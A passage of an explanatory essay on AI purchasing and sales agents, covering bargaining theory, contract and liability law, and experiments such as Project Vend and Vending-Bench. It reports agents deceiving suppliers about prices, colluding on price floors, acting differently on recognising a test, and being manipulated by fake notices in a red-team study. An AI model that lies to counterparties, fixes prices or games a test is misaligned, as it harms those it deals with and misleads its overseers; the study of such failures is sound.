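The discount factor applies to a round of bargaining, which may last minutes. An agent scored at the end of the month gives full weight to the whole month, so on the 3rd it can haggle for a week as patiently as anyone. It is at a disadvantage when the talks could run past the 31st. Osborne and Rubinstein's *Modeling Bargaining* (2005) shows that with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting, whoever makes the last offer gets everything. The workshop can resume talks with February's agent, so the end of January is a deadline of this kind only for the current agent. The workshop therefore has the same reason as the buyer of surplus stock to wait until the last evening.

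A rival counterparty helps an agent only if dealing with it is worth more than what the agent would get from bargaining anyway. In an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein, both parties can leave for an outside option after each round. The options make no difference if each is worth less than its holder would get from the bargaining. An agent that can expect 18 from the workshop gains nothing from a second workshop whose repair would leave it with 15, but it would gain from one that left it with 40.

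A fixed reserve price can prevent much of the loss without changing the agent's horizon. Suppose the firm orders the agent to reject any split that gives the firm less than 50, and the workshop knows that the agent will obey. Waiting can't get the workshop a better deal, so it may as well offer 50 at once, even if the agent cares about nothing beyond the next minute. The firm needs a rough idea of what the repair is worth to both sides, since a reserve price of 95 could leave it with a broken machine. Osborne and Rubinstein also show that if both parties discount delay and only one can make offers, that one takes the whole surplus, even if it is very impatient. An agent that sells at fixed, non-negotiable prices therefore risks losing much less to a patient buyer.

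The percentages are a benchmark from which people often depart. Osborne and Rubinstein note that when one person makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the model predicts that the proposer takes everything, but experiments often end near an even split or a two-thirds to one-third split. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome in a laboratory version of Rubinstein's game with unequal discount factors. A workshop owner might offer an impatient agent more than 18%, out of fairness or because the owner expects an insulting offer to be refused.

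### Which markets leave room for extraction

Laibson compares two mistaken buyers. One believes that eating an apple will save her life and values it at $10 million, but she pays the same price as everyone else because any shop will sell her one. The other believes that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, so he can charge her more. Similarly, an agent's indifference to next month costs little when the agent buys flour or printer paper at a public price, but much more when one counterparty can tailor an offer to it.

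Deployers are therefore most exposed when they deal with a single counterparty on terms written for that deal. Examples include custom software, spare parts from a sole manufacturer, the settlement of a dispute, and the renewal of a contract with a supplier that would be expensive to replace. In the last case, suppliers may have competed hard for the original contract and passed some of their expected profits back to the buyer through better initial terms. An episode-myopic agent takes that benefit in the month it signs, and in later months the deployer has to deal with a supplier that no longer has a rival.

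Having many sellers doesn't remove the loss if the agent can't compare their offers. Laibson reports a model in which buyers misjudge the value of each offer by a random, normally distributed amount. Going from ten sellers to a million cuts the markup only to about a third of its original level. A longer goal horizon would not correct such misjudgements, but it would help an agent that understands the offers and ignores the terms that take effect later. That can happen even with standard goods. Ten mills may quote nearly the same price for flour while their order forms add a two-year minimum purchase, an automatic renewal or a surcharge for late payment. If the agent chooses on today's price alone, competition among the mills does little to improve those terms.

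## Who pays when an AI agent makes a bad deal

If a bakery's AI agent accepts a flour order with a two-year minimum purchase buried in it, the bakery loses money only if it has to honour that term and nobody else covers the loss. The argument that losses push deployers toward longer-horizon agents depends on both conditions. Whether they hold depends on contract law and the parties' own terms, and then on how prices and insurance premiums respond.

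An AI agent can cause losses by harming outsiders, for instance by breaking into another company's servers, or by making a bad deal with its own principal's money. Much of the public debate is about harm to outsiders. For example, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, discusses a US Senate bill that would make companies liable for agents that hack. The argument about horizons concerns only bad deals, in which the other party gains roughly what the principal loses.

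### The deal usually binds the firm

Suppose the bakery's agent accepts the mill's surcharge and the owner never sees the order form. In most of the United States, the owner couldn't get out of the contract by arguing that nobody at the bakery agreed to it. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for the states, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms or knew about the deal. The definition of an electronic agent covers any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review, so it applies to software much simpler than a language model. Every state except New York has adopted the model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

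The federal *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (U.S. Congress, 2000) has a similar rule for interstate commerce. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. The intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. In one example, a computer issues a purchase order when it receives certain inventory information, and the order counts as the act of the computer's owner, just as if an authorised employee had typed it. The comments assume software that stays within its preset programming, but they also anticipate programs that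 learn from experience, and they leave courts room to take account of them.

These statutes remove one objection to a contract and leave the others to ordinary law, so a firm can still argue that its agent had no authority to make a particular deal. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses this problem for shopping agents, which may exceed their authority when they fill gaps in their instructions. It gives the hypothetical example of a user who has to pay to keep 100 self-heating mugs of matcha going at once. But an episode-myopic agent can lose money without exceeding its authority. The bakery told its agent to order flour, and the agent accepted the surcharge as part of that deal. Unless the mill knew that the owner had forbidden such terms, the bakery would probably have to pay.

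A firm can also have to pay for what its agent tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

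Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this a remarkable submission, because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price of the two tickets and the reduced fare for both. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

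Rivers found that the airline had negligently misled a customer who reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He didn't enforce the answer as a contract, but the ruling cost the airline at least as much as honouring it would have. The case has no clear connection to horizons. If the chatbot simply had the policy wrong, a chatbot with a longer horizon would have given the same answer. A sales agent with a short horizon could cause a similar loss without misunderstanding any policy. If its score depends on today's profit, it may promise three years of free repairs to win a sale that earns the shop 40, even though it predicts the repairs will cost 70.

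### Undoing the deal for mistake

Courts sometimes release a party from a contract made by mistake, which shifts the loss to the counterparty. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how narrow this exception can be when software makes the deal.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. As the offers ran out, the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether and might be unable to repay, and it bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, whose programmer had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the market was nearly empty, while the going rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about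 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. The software on both sides had worked as programmed, so nobody was mistaken about the trades' terms. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't fail, but the majority didn't consider this the kind of mistake that undoes a contract.

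Even if it had been, the customers would have needed to show that B2C2 knew about the mistake, or that it should have known and had behaved unconscionably. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so the judges looked at what its programmer knew. They asked whether he knew or should have known, at any time up to the trades, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against the unexpected, so the defence failed.

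One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2's own programmer had seen the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

The firm with the monthly purchasing agent would probably have a weaker case than Quoine's customers. Its agent read the supplier's clause, understood that it would cost 150 in February, and accepted it for a gain of 100 in January. The firm wrongly assumed that its agent would give weight to February's costs, and that error is closer to a false belief about how a system works than to a mistake about the contract's terms.

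Under Mance's approach, the firm might escape a clause that cost 1,500, because any reasonable supplier would see that something had gone wrong. The approach would help much less with a clause that cost 150, since a firm short of cash might agree to that on purpose. Mistake law therefore seems more likely to limit occasional large losses than to stop a steady loss of 50 a month.

A supplier that sets out to exploit agents might be in a weaker position than B2C2. The majority left open the possibility of relief when a programmer foresees other people's mistakes and designs software to profit from them. They also framed their test for deterministic software, so a court would have to decide how to apply it to a language model, which can answer the same offer in different ways for reasons its developer may not know.

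American law gives people a specific right to undo some errors, but it mainly protects those who deal with somebody else's agent. Suppose a shopper wants 100 widgets, types 1,000 into a shop's automated system and gets no chance to correct the order. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, she can cancel if she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The right covers only human errors. If the electronic agent makes the error, the parties must rely on any checking procedure they agreed on, or on the general law of mistake.

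The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a guide to the law on shopping agents, reads the same provision more broadly, suggesting that users may be able to undo an agent's purchases if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The drafters' comments support the narrower reading, under which the provision adds to the risk of running a sales agent and does little for someone whose own agent buys the wrong thing.

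### What shops, banks and card networks allow

Some retailers' terms now cover purchases made by AI agents. The March 22 version of Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) lets a shopper give an AI agent access to their account if both the shopper and Target approve the agent. The agent may sign in, fill carts, place orders and start returns, within any limits the shopper sets. Target treats the agent's purchases as authorised by the shopper, who must review the account and promptly report any activity outside the agent's permissions. Target takes no responsibility for the conduct of a third party's agent and doesn't guarantee that the agent will do exactly what the shopper intends.

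The technology journalist Rob Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, takes this to mean that customers must pay even when the agent orders the wrong items. The terms are somewhat less strict, because in a dispute Target considers the permissions in force at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the applicable law. A Target spokesperson also said that customers can return or exchange the agent's purchases under the standard policy. However, a general permission to place orders would normally cover a purchase that looks cheap today and becomes expensive later.

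A right of return is also less useful against this kind of loss than against an obvious error. A shopper who receives the wrong shoes knows as soon as she opens the box. If her agent chooses a printer because it is $30 cheaper, but the ink costs an extra $15 a month, a 30-day return period may end before she buys her second cartridge. Losses from a short horizon arrive late by definition, so any remedy with a deadline is more likely to expire before they appear.

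A consumer can instead tell the bank that the payment was unauthorised. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that the consumer would have to show that they received no benefit from the payment. That is hard for someone whose agent ordered 260 of an item, because they may have received all 260. The firm also raises the possible argument that somebody fraudulently induced the consumer to share their details by promising that the agent wouldn't make such a purchase.

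Card networks are still working out their approach. Mastercard says it is now working with partners, including AI platforms, to answer whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the shopper who delegated the purchase should pay when an agent orders the wrong underwear. Its tokens for agent payments tie each agent to a particular user, which helps establish whose agent made a purchase but not whether the purchase was a good one.

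An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, calls many of these disputes "misauthorized" transactions. The user delegated something, the agent was genuine and the payment was valid, but the result wasn't what the user expected. One example is a subscription that renews automatically without the user's agreement. The user, merchant, payment company and AI platform can each plausibly argue that someone else should pay, and the outcome may depend on who has the best records. If a short-horizon agent made the purchase, the merchant would often have a good record of the agent accepting the later charges along with the other terms.

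### Claims against the developer

A deployer that can't recover its losses from the counterparty might turn to the company that built the agent, but the contracts make this difficult. Dickinson Wright reported in November 2026 that one of the largest builders of agents had updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. OpenAI's *Business terms* similarly make the customer solely responsible for all use of the outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. Its *Service terms* also make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT responsible for the actions and configurations they enable.

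The workplace publication Reworked finds the same pattern across the industry. Every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims warranties on accuracy and excludes consequential losses, which are losses that follow indirectly from a failure. Providers typically cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The firm in the purchasing example loses 600 over the year. If it pays 20 a month for its agent, such a cap would limit damages to 240. The provider could also argue that it owes nothing, because the agent maximised the monthly cash balance as the firm had asked.

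These clauses have limits. As PYMNTS reports, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that contracts between businesses and their vendors don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at disclaimers by a party that designed or controlled the agent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might find a term unconscionable if it puts all responsibility on users. Since January 2026, California law has also stopped companies that build, alter or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by blaming the harm on the system's own autonomous action.

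None of this does much for a business that accepted the terms and then lost money on a deal its agent had authority to make. The California law removes an excuse but doesn't settle which company should pay. A court is also more likely to protect a consumer who never read the terms than a firm that could have set its own limits on the agent.

Some companies may choose to accept the risk. An earlier part of Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* compares shopping agents with payment services, where some companies act as the "merchant of record" and take on part of the liability. An agent provider could find a third party to do the same, or accept stronger duties to its users to earn their trust.

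### When the deployer spends someone else's money

The bakery is both deployer and principal, so it chooses the agent and pays for the agent's bad deals. With consumer shopping agents, these roles are often separate. A platform selects the model, decides what counts as a good purchase and runs the agent, while the user supplies the money. The Future of Privacy Forum lists examples from OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon.

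Suppose a user asks such an agent for a video subscription, and the platform scores the agent on the price at checkout. One service costs $5 for the first month and $20 for each month after that. Another costs $12 every month. The agent chooses the first, and over a year the user pays $225 instead of $144. The platform loses nothing directly. If it takes 2% of what the merchant collects, it earns $4.50 from the worse deal, compared with $2.88 from the better one. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a platform that charges merchants for a listing, or favours its own goods, might violate antitrust and consumer protection law. But a platform can produce this result without favouring any seller, simply by scoring its agent on the first payment.

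The platform loses if the user notices the extra $81, blames the agent and leaves. This is far from certain. In Project Deal, an experiment in which AI agents traded on people's behalf, the people who got worse deals didn't notice. A confirmation screen may not help the user much either. If she sees "$5 today" and taps "buy", the platform and the merchant have evidence that she approved the purchase.

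Quoine's customers were in a similar position. The exchange designed and ran the software that bought ether in their names at 250 times the market price. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that if Quoine had let the trades stand, the customers would have had to make up the shortfall in their accounts, though they might then have had a claim against Quoine. Quoine instead cancelled the trades, which made Quoine itself liable to B2C2.

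The person who chooses an agent and the party that bears its losses can also differ within a single firm. Suppose a purchasing manager earns a bonus for savings in the current quarter. An agent that takes discounts now and leaves surcharges for later helps the manager, especially if the manager expects to change jobs before the surcharges arrive. The firm, as the deployer, bears the loss, but the manager choosing the agent has a short horizon too. Dickinson Wright adds that employees sometimes use agents without the IT or legal department knowing, in which case nobody may have checked how the agent weighs later costs.

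### Who ends up poorer

The party that pays the supplier may recover some of the money from others. Suppose the mill's surcharges add 2 cents to the cost of each loaf. If only one bakery pays them, competition keeps it from raising its prices, so its owners earn less. If every bakery in town uses the same agent, they all face the same extra cost and the price of bread rises.

Economists use the same calculation here as for a sales tax. In a competitive market, the share of a small cost per unit that buyers end up paying is approximately

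$$\frac{e_S}{e_S + e_D},$$

where $e_S$ is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and $e_D$ is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If $e_S$ is 3 and $e_D$ is 1, the customers pay 1.5 of the 2 cents and the bakeries pay the other half cent. Deployers therefore have the least to lose per loaf when all their rivals have the same problem, even though the total loss is then at its largest. Each bakery would still gain by fixing its own agent, because it could sell at the higher price without the extra cost.

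Insurance could weaken that incentive. Suppose 100 firms insure themselves against losses from their agents. Fifty use short-horizon agents that lose 600 a year each, and the other fifty lose nothing. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone 300 a year to cover its payouts. When one firm switches to an agent that avoids the losses, payouts fall by 600, but the insurer spreads the reduction over 100 customers, so the firm that switched saves only 6. If the insurer instead asked which agent each firm used and set premiums accordingly, the firm would save the full 600.

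An insurer would have good reason not to cover these losses in full. With full cover, the purchasing firm could keep the 100 it receives for each clause and claim back the 150 it pays a month later. It would then gain from every bad deal and have a reason to let its agent sign as many as possible. To prevent this, the insurer could exclude deals that the agent had authority to make, or set a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer has to pay. A deductible of 200 per deal would leave the firm to bear the whole loss from each of the supplier's clauses. Insurance therefore seems better suited to rare, large failures than to a steady series of smaller losses, most of which the deployer would probably have to bear itself.

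The developer loses money only if customers leave, pay less or have a right to a refund. Suppose it has sold the purchasing agent to 1,000 firms, each of which loses 600 a year, and that it could train a version with a longer goal horizon for 400,000. Together the firms would save 600,000 a year, but no single firm would pay 400,000 to save 600 a year. If the firms understood the problem, the developer could recover its costs by charging each of them an extra 400. Otherwise, it would have little reason to train the new version.

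If the developer had guaranteed to refund the losses, it would instead save 200,000 in the first year by training the new version, as long as enough firms noticed their losses to claim the full refund. It would also see claims from all 1,000 firms, which would make a pattern easier to find than in one firm's accounts. The guarantee would need limits similar to an insurer's, since firms could otherwise profit from bad deals at the developer's expense. The developer would also weigh retraining against cheaper ways to reduce claims, such as refusing to cover any contract that runs past the end of the month.

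The table compares four arrangements, assuming that the deal is valid and within the agent's authority.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Can that party change the agent's horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own purchasing agent | The firm | Mainly its owners if rivals avoid the loss; partly its customers if rivals share it | The owners can have the firm switch agents or change how it scores this one, but usually can't retrain the model. Its customers can't do either. |
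| A shop's sales agent | The shop | The shop's owners or customers, in the same way | The owners have the same options as above, and the customers again have none. |
| A consumer's shopping agent, run by a platform | The consumer, less anything a return or payment dispute recovers | Usually the consumer; the platform too if users leave | The consumer can only switch platforms or set limits. The platform can choose another model or change the scoring, but often has little to lose. |
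| An agent sold with a guarantee | The user, who then claims a refund | The guarantor, up to the guarantee's limit; users in general if it raises its fees | Yes, if the guarantor is the developer. An outside guarantor can only set conditions and prices. |

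## What AI agents lose to counterparties, and whether short horizons are the cause

Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents run shops, haggle over second-hand goods and bargain with opponents designed to exploit them, and the agents have often lost money. A loss supports the argument about horizons only if a longer goal horizon alone would have prevented it. None of the losses in these studies clearly meets this condition, although a few come close.

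### A shop that sold below cost

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler.

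When employees asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

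Customers gained much of what the shop lost. A short horizon doesn't explain why the agent sold cubes below cost, because each of those sales lost money immediately. If it knew the cost, an agent that cared only about that day's profit would have had as much reason to refuse as one that cared about the next ten years. A short horizon doesn't explain buying the cubes either, since an agent scored on today's cash has no reason to spend it on stock for next week.

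The discounts are a closer case. An employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This resembles the behavior of a present-biased agent, which plans to refuse next month's bad deal and then accepts it. But a present-biased agent abandons its plan to get something it values right away, and an unnecessary discount brings in less money today. If Claudius gained anything at the time, it was the customer's approval.

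After the first phase, Anthropic likewise speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and it also listed learning and memory as substantial problems. After a second phase, it suspected that helpfulness training caused many of the shop's difficulties, because the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

A longer horizon would not by itself fix this. An agent that wants to please customers for ten years still has a reason to give discounts. It would also have some reason to keep the shop solvent so that it could go on pleasing them, but little reason to refuse a giveaway as small as one bag of chips, which wouldn't bankrupt the shop.

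Helpfulness and short horizons may still be connected. If a developer rewards a model for how much people like each reply, the model may learn to optimize for immediate approval and ignore what happens after the conversation. Project Vend can't separate these explanations, because neither phase varied only the agent's horizon.

### The second phase and the onion contract

For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It showed Claudius what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Loss-making weeks became rare over the second phase, even as the business opened machines in New York and London.

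Seymour Cash probably deserves little of the credit. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

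One proposed contract from this phase looked a little like the supplier's clause in the purchasing example. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the fixed price and the actual one. If onions cost $0.80, the top of one supplier's price range, the shop would owe $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

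Like the supplier's clause, this contract could have imposed a cost in a later month. But it paid the shop nothing up front, so an agent that ignored January would have had no reason to sign it. The agents were thinking about January but overlooked the law. The shop also lost no money, because the contract never took effect.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory and that the business went bankrupt. Even an agent with a one-day horizon would have had a reason to refuse each giveaway,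 because the business could have sold the stock that day.

### Losses within a single negotiation

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what to buy and sell and how to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again.

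Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000.

Haiku got worse prices than Opus. Among items that sold in at least two runs, sellers received $2.68 more on average with Opus than with Haiku, and buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku's users didn't lose this money, because nobody exchanged goods based on the mixed runs.

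Each negotiation ended when the agents agreed on a price, so there were no later costs for Haiku to ignore. Impatience could still have hurt Haiku, since an impatient party gets a smaller share in Rubinstein's bargaining model. For example, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and accepted $35, while Opus asked $60 and competing bids raised the price to $65. But a simpler explanation is that Haiku, the weaker model, was worse at judging what buyers would pay.

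*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that negotiate consumer purchases, found that the agents could cost their users money by overspending or accepting unreasonable deals. An agent that exceeds its user's budget does so at the moment of purchase, so even an agent that cared only about that purchase would have had a reason to stop.

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) looked for ways a determined counterparty could exploit an agent. They had GPT-5.2 play four simple economic games against a fixed target agent and searched for instructions that increased GPT-5.2's profit. The search kept whichever instructions earned the most, without using a list of known attacks or a judge to label the messages.

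In one game, two players had up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 points. If they agreed, each player had 30 points deducted, which left a combined gain of 40. If they failed to agree, both got zero. Before the search, the opponent earned 20 to 22 points against each of six target models, or about half of the available gain. After the search, it earned between 39 and 65. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it took 95 of the 100 points. The target received 5, so after the deduction it was 25 points worse off than if it had refused the deal.

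The opponent often got these results by inventing official notices, deadlines or technical faults. In one message, it claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares and that an offer of 95 to 5 in its own favour really gave the target 95. The target's score for that same game included the loss. To avoid it, the target needed to understand the offer correctly or ignore the fake instruction.

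Wang and colleagues then showed each target its most damaging games, had it write a short list of rules based on them, and added the rules to its instructions. Against the same opponent, all six targets went from an average loss to an average gain of 1.6 to 9.3 points. An even split would have earned them 20, so the rules prevented the worst deals without making the targets good bargainers. Preliminary tests suggest that the improvement mostly lasts when the opponent searches for new tactics. A rule could also stop an agent from signing away next month's money, but these games couldn't test that because they had no future payoffs.

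### A simulated year of business

Longer experiments give an agent more opportunity to neglect the future. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine that an agent manages over more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into repetitive "meltdown" loops. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window, its working memory, filled up. Forgetting an order shows that an agent has trouble completing a long task, but not that it places no value on next month's profit.

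Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds suppliers who may try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or using bait-and-switch tactics. Suppliers may also go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and tries to finish a simulated year with as much money as possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the benchmark a test of reliability over long tasks in its summary, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*.

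Some losses in this simulation did come from suppliers. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted them too much, buying soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6. It also paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Paying early is nearly the opposite of the mistake a short horizon would produce, because the agent gives up money now for goods later.

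Newer models earn much more, and some now deceive their suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

Claude Fable 5.2 did less well, coming 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model had read the benchmark's paper, recognized that it was taking a test, and suspected that its counterparties were fake. It haggled weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices.

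Small orders are one of the cases where a short horizon is a more plausible cause, since an agent that placed little value on future savings would avoid buying in bulk. But an agent that expects a supplier to cheat it or disappear has a reason to risk less on each order, however far ahead it looks. Fable 5.2 might have ordered just as cautiously even with a longer horizon, given the same suspicions.

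The scoring in Vending-Bench 2 also makes it hard for a supplier to exploit a short horizon. Only the balance at the end of the year counts, so the whole year is one episode. A supplier could exploit the horizon only near the end, with a bill due after the last day.

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games against each other, each made less on average than it had when running alone. Because the agents face the same rivals all year, one that takes advantage of a rival early may be worse off for it later.

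Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on an earlier contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A short-sighted seller might do this to win extra sales today, even at the risk of a price war. A far-sighted seller might also do it if it had planned to mislead its rivals. The undercutting would be a loss from a short horizon only if GPT-5.6 Sol later lost more from it than it gained from the early sales. A deployer might also prefer that its agent not fix prices at all.

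Futurism reports that in another Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate rivals at a considerable markup. If the rivals had run out of stock, better planning could have saved them money. But even an agent that cared only about the current month would want enough stock for next week, so such a loss needn't come from a short goal horizon.

Agents that run real businesses have often lost money because they had too few customers. The fifteen businesses shown in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which AI agents invent and run their own companies, had made twelve sales between them by December 2026. Each had lost between $18 and $503, for a total of $2,742. Slashdot describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that was losing money fast and had no customers.

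*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which many agent-run firms went bankrupt, and the researchers pointed to ordinary coordination failures between agents. A longer horizon might help a firm invest in finding customers or working with its suppliers, but these losses don't show that a counterparty exploited the agents' indifference to the future.

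### Changing the horizon directly

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, varied the horizon in the agents' instructions. Three agents traded shares whose payout depended on the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Each started with £1,000 and some private information, and they took turns for three, six or nine rounds in total. Galanis told some agents to maximise their expected payoff in the current round and ignore future rounds. He told the others to maximise the sum across all rounds and consider how each trade would affect later prices and the other traders' beliefs.

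Galanis ran 1,772 markets in the first wave of the experiment, with models including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The instruction had no detectable effect on the traders' profits or on how close the final price came to the true value. The average trader lost £46. Agents lost more in markets where they had to reason about what several others knew, and those built on more capable models tended to earn more.

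Economic theory predicts that the instruction shouldn't affect price accuracy in these markets, so that result alone doesn't show whether the agents could plan. Their public messages are better evidence, because an agent that has made its last trade can share its private information without reducing its profit. But the agents became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where the agent trading in round 6 still had another turn. The first two traders showed little or no extra openness at their last turns. Galanis takes this as evidence that the agents couldn't plan ahead, which might also explain why the instruction made so little difference.

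If he is right, lengthening an agent's goal horizon may not be enough to prevent a loss. An agent that cares in January about the money it will have in February still has to work out what a clause will cost. But the models that wrote these messages date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may plan better. When Galanis ran more markets in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prices were more accurate in the three easier types of market but not in the hardest.

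An instruction to ignore later rounds also may not change the preferences a model learned in training. Similarly, a model asked whether it would prefer $100 today or $150 next month may give the answer it expects from a person, and it doesn't receive the money either way. Its answer might therefore be weak evidence of what it would do with a firm's account.

None of these experiments gave an agent a clear chance to take money in one scored period and cause a larger loss in the next. So the lack of documented losses from short horizons is only weak evidence that such losses would be rare if firms scored their agents monthly.

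A better test could keep Vending-Bench's simulated year and change the scoring. One group of agents would aim for the highest balance at the end of the year. In the other group, a new agent would take over the accounts each month and aim for the highest balance at the end of that month. A supplier would offer both groups $100 now in exchange for $150 next month.

If only the monthly agents accepted, the loss would pass the horizon test. If both groups accepted throughout the year, the cause would probably be something else, such as poor arithmetic or a tendency to please the supplier. If both refused, the models might give weight to the firm's future money even when their score doesn't include it. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, so the test need not be expensive.

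### What owners notice and what they blame

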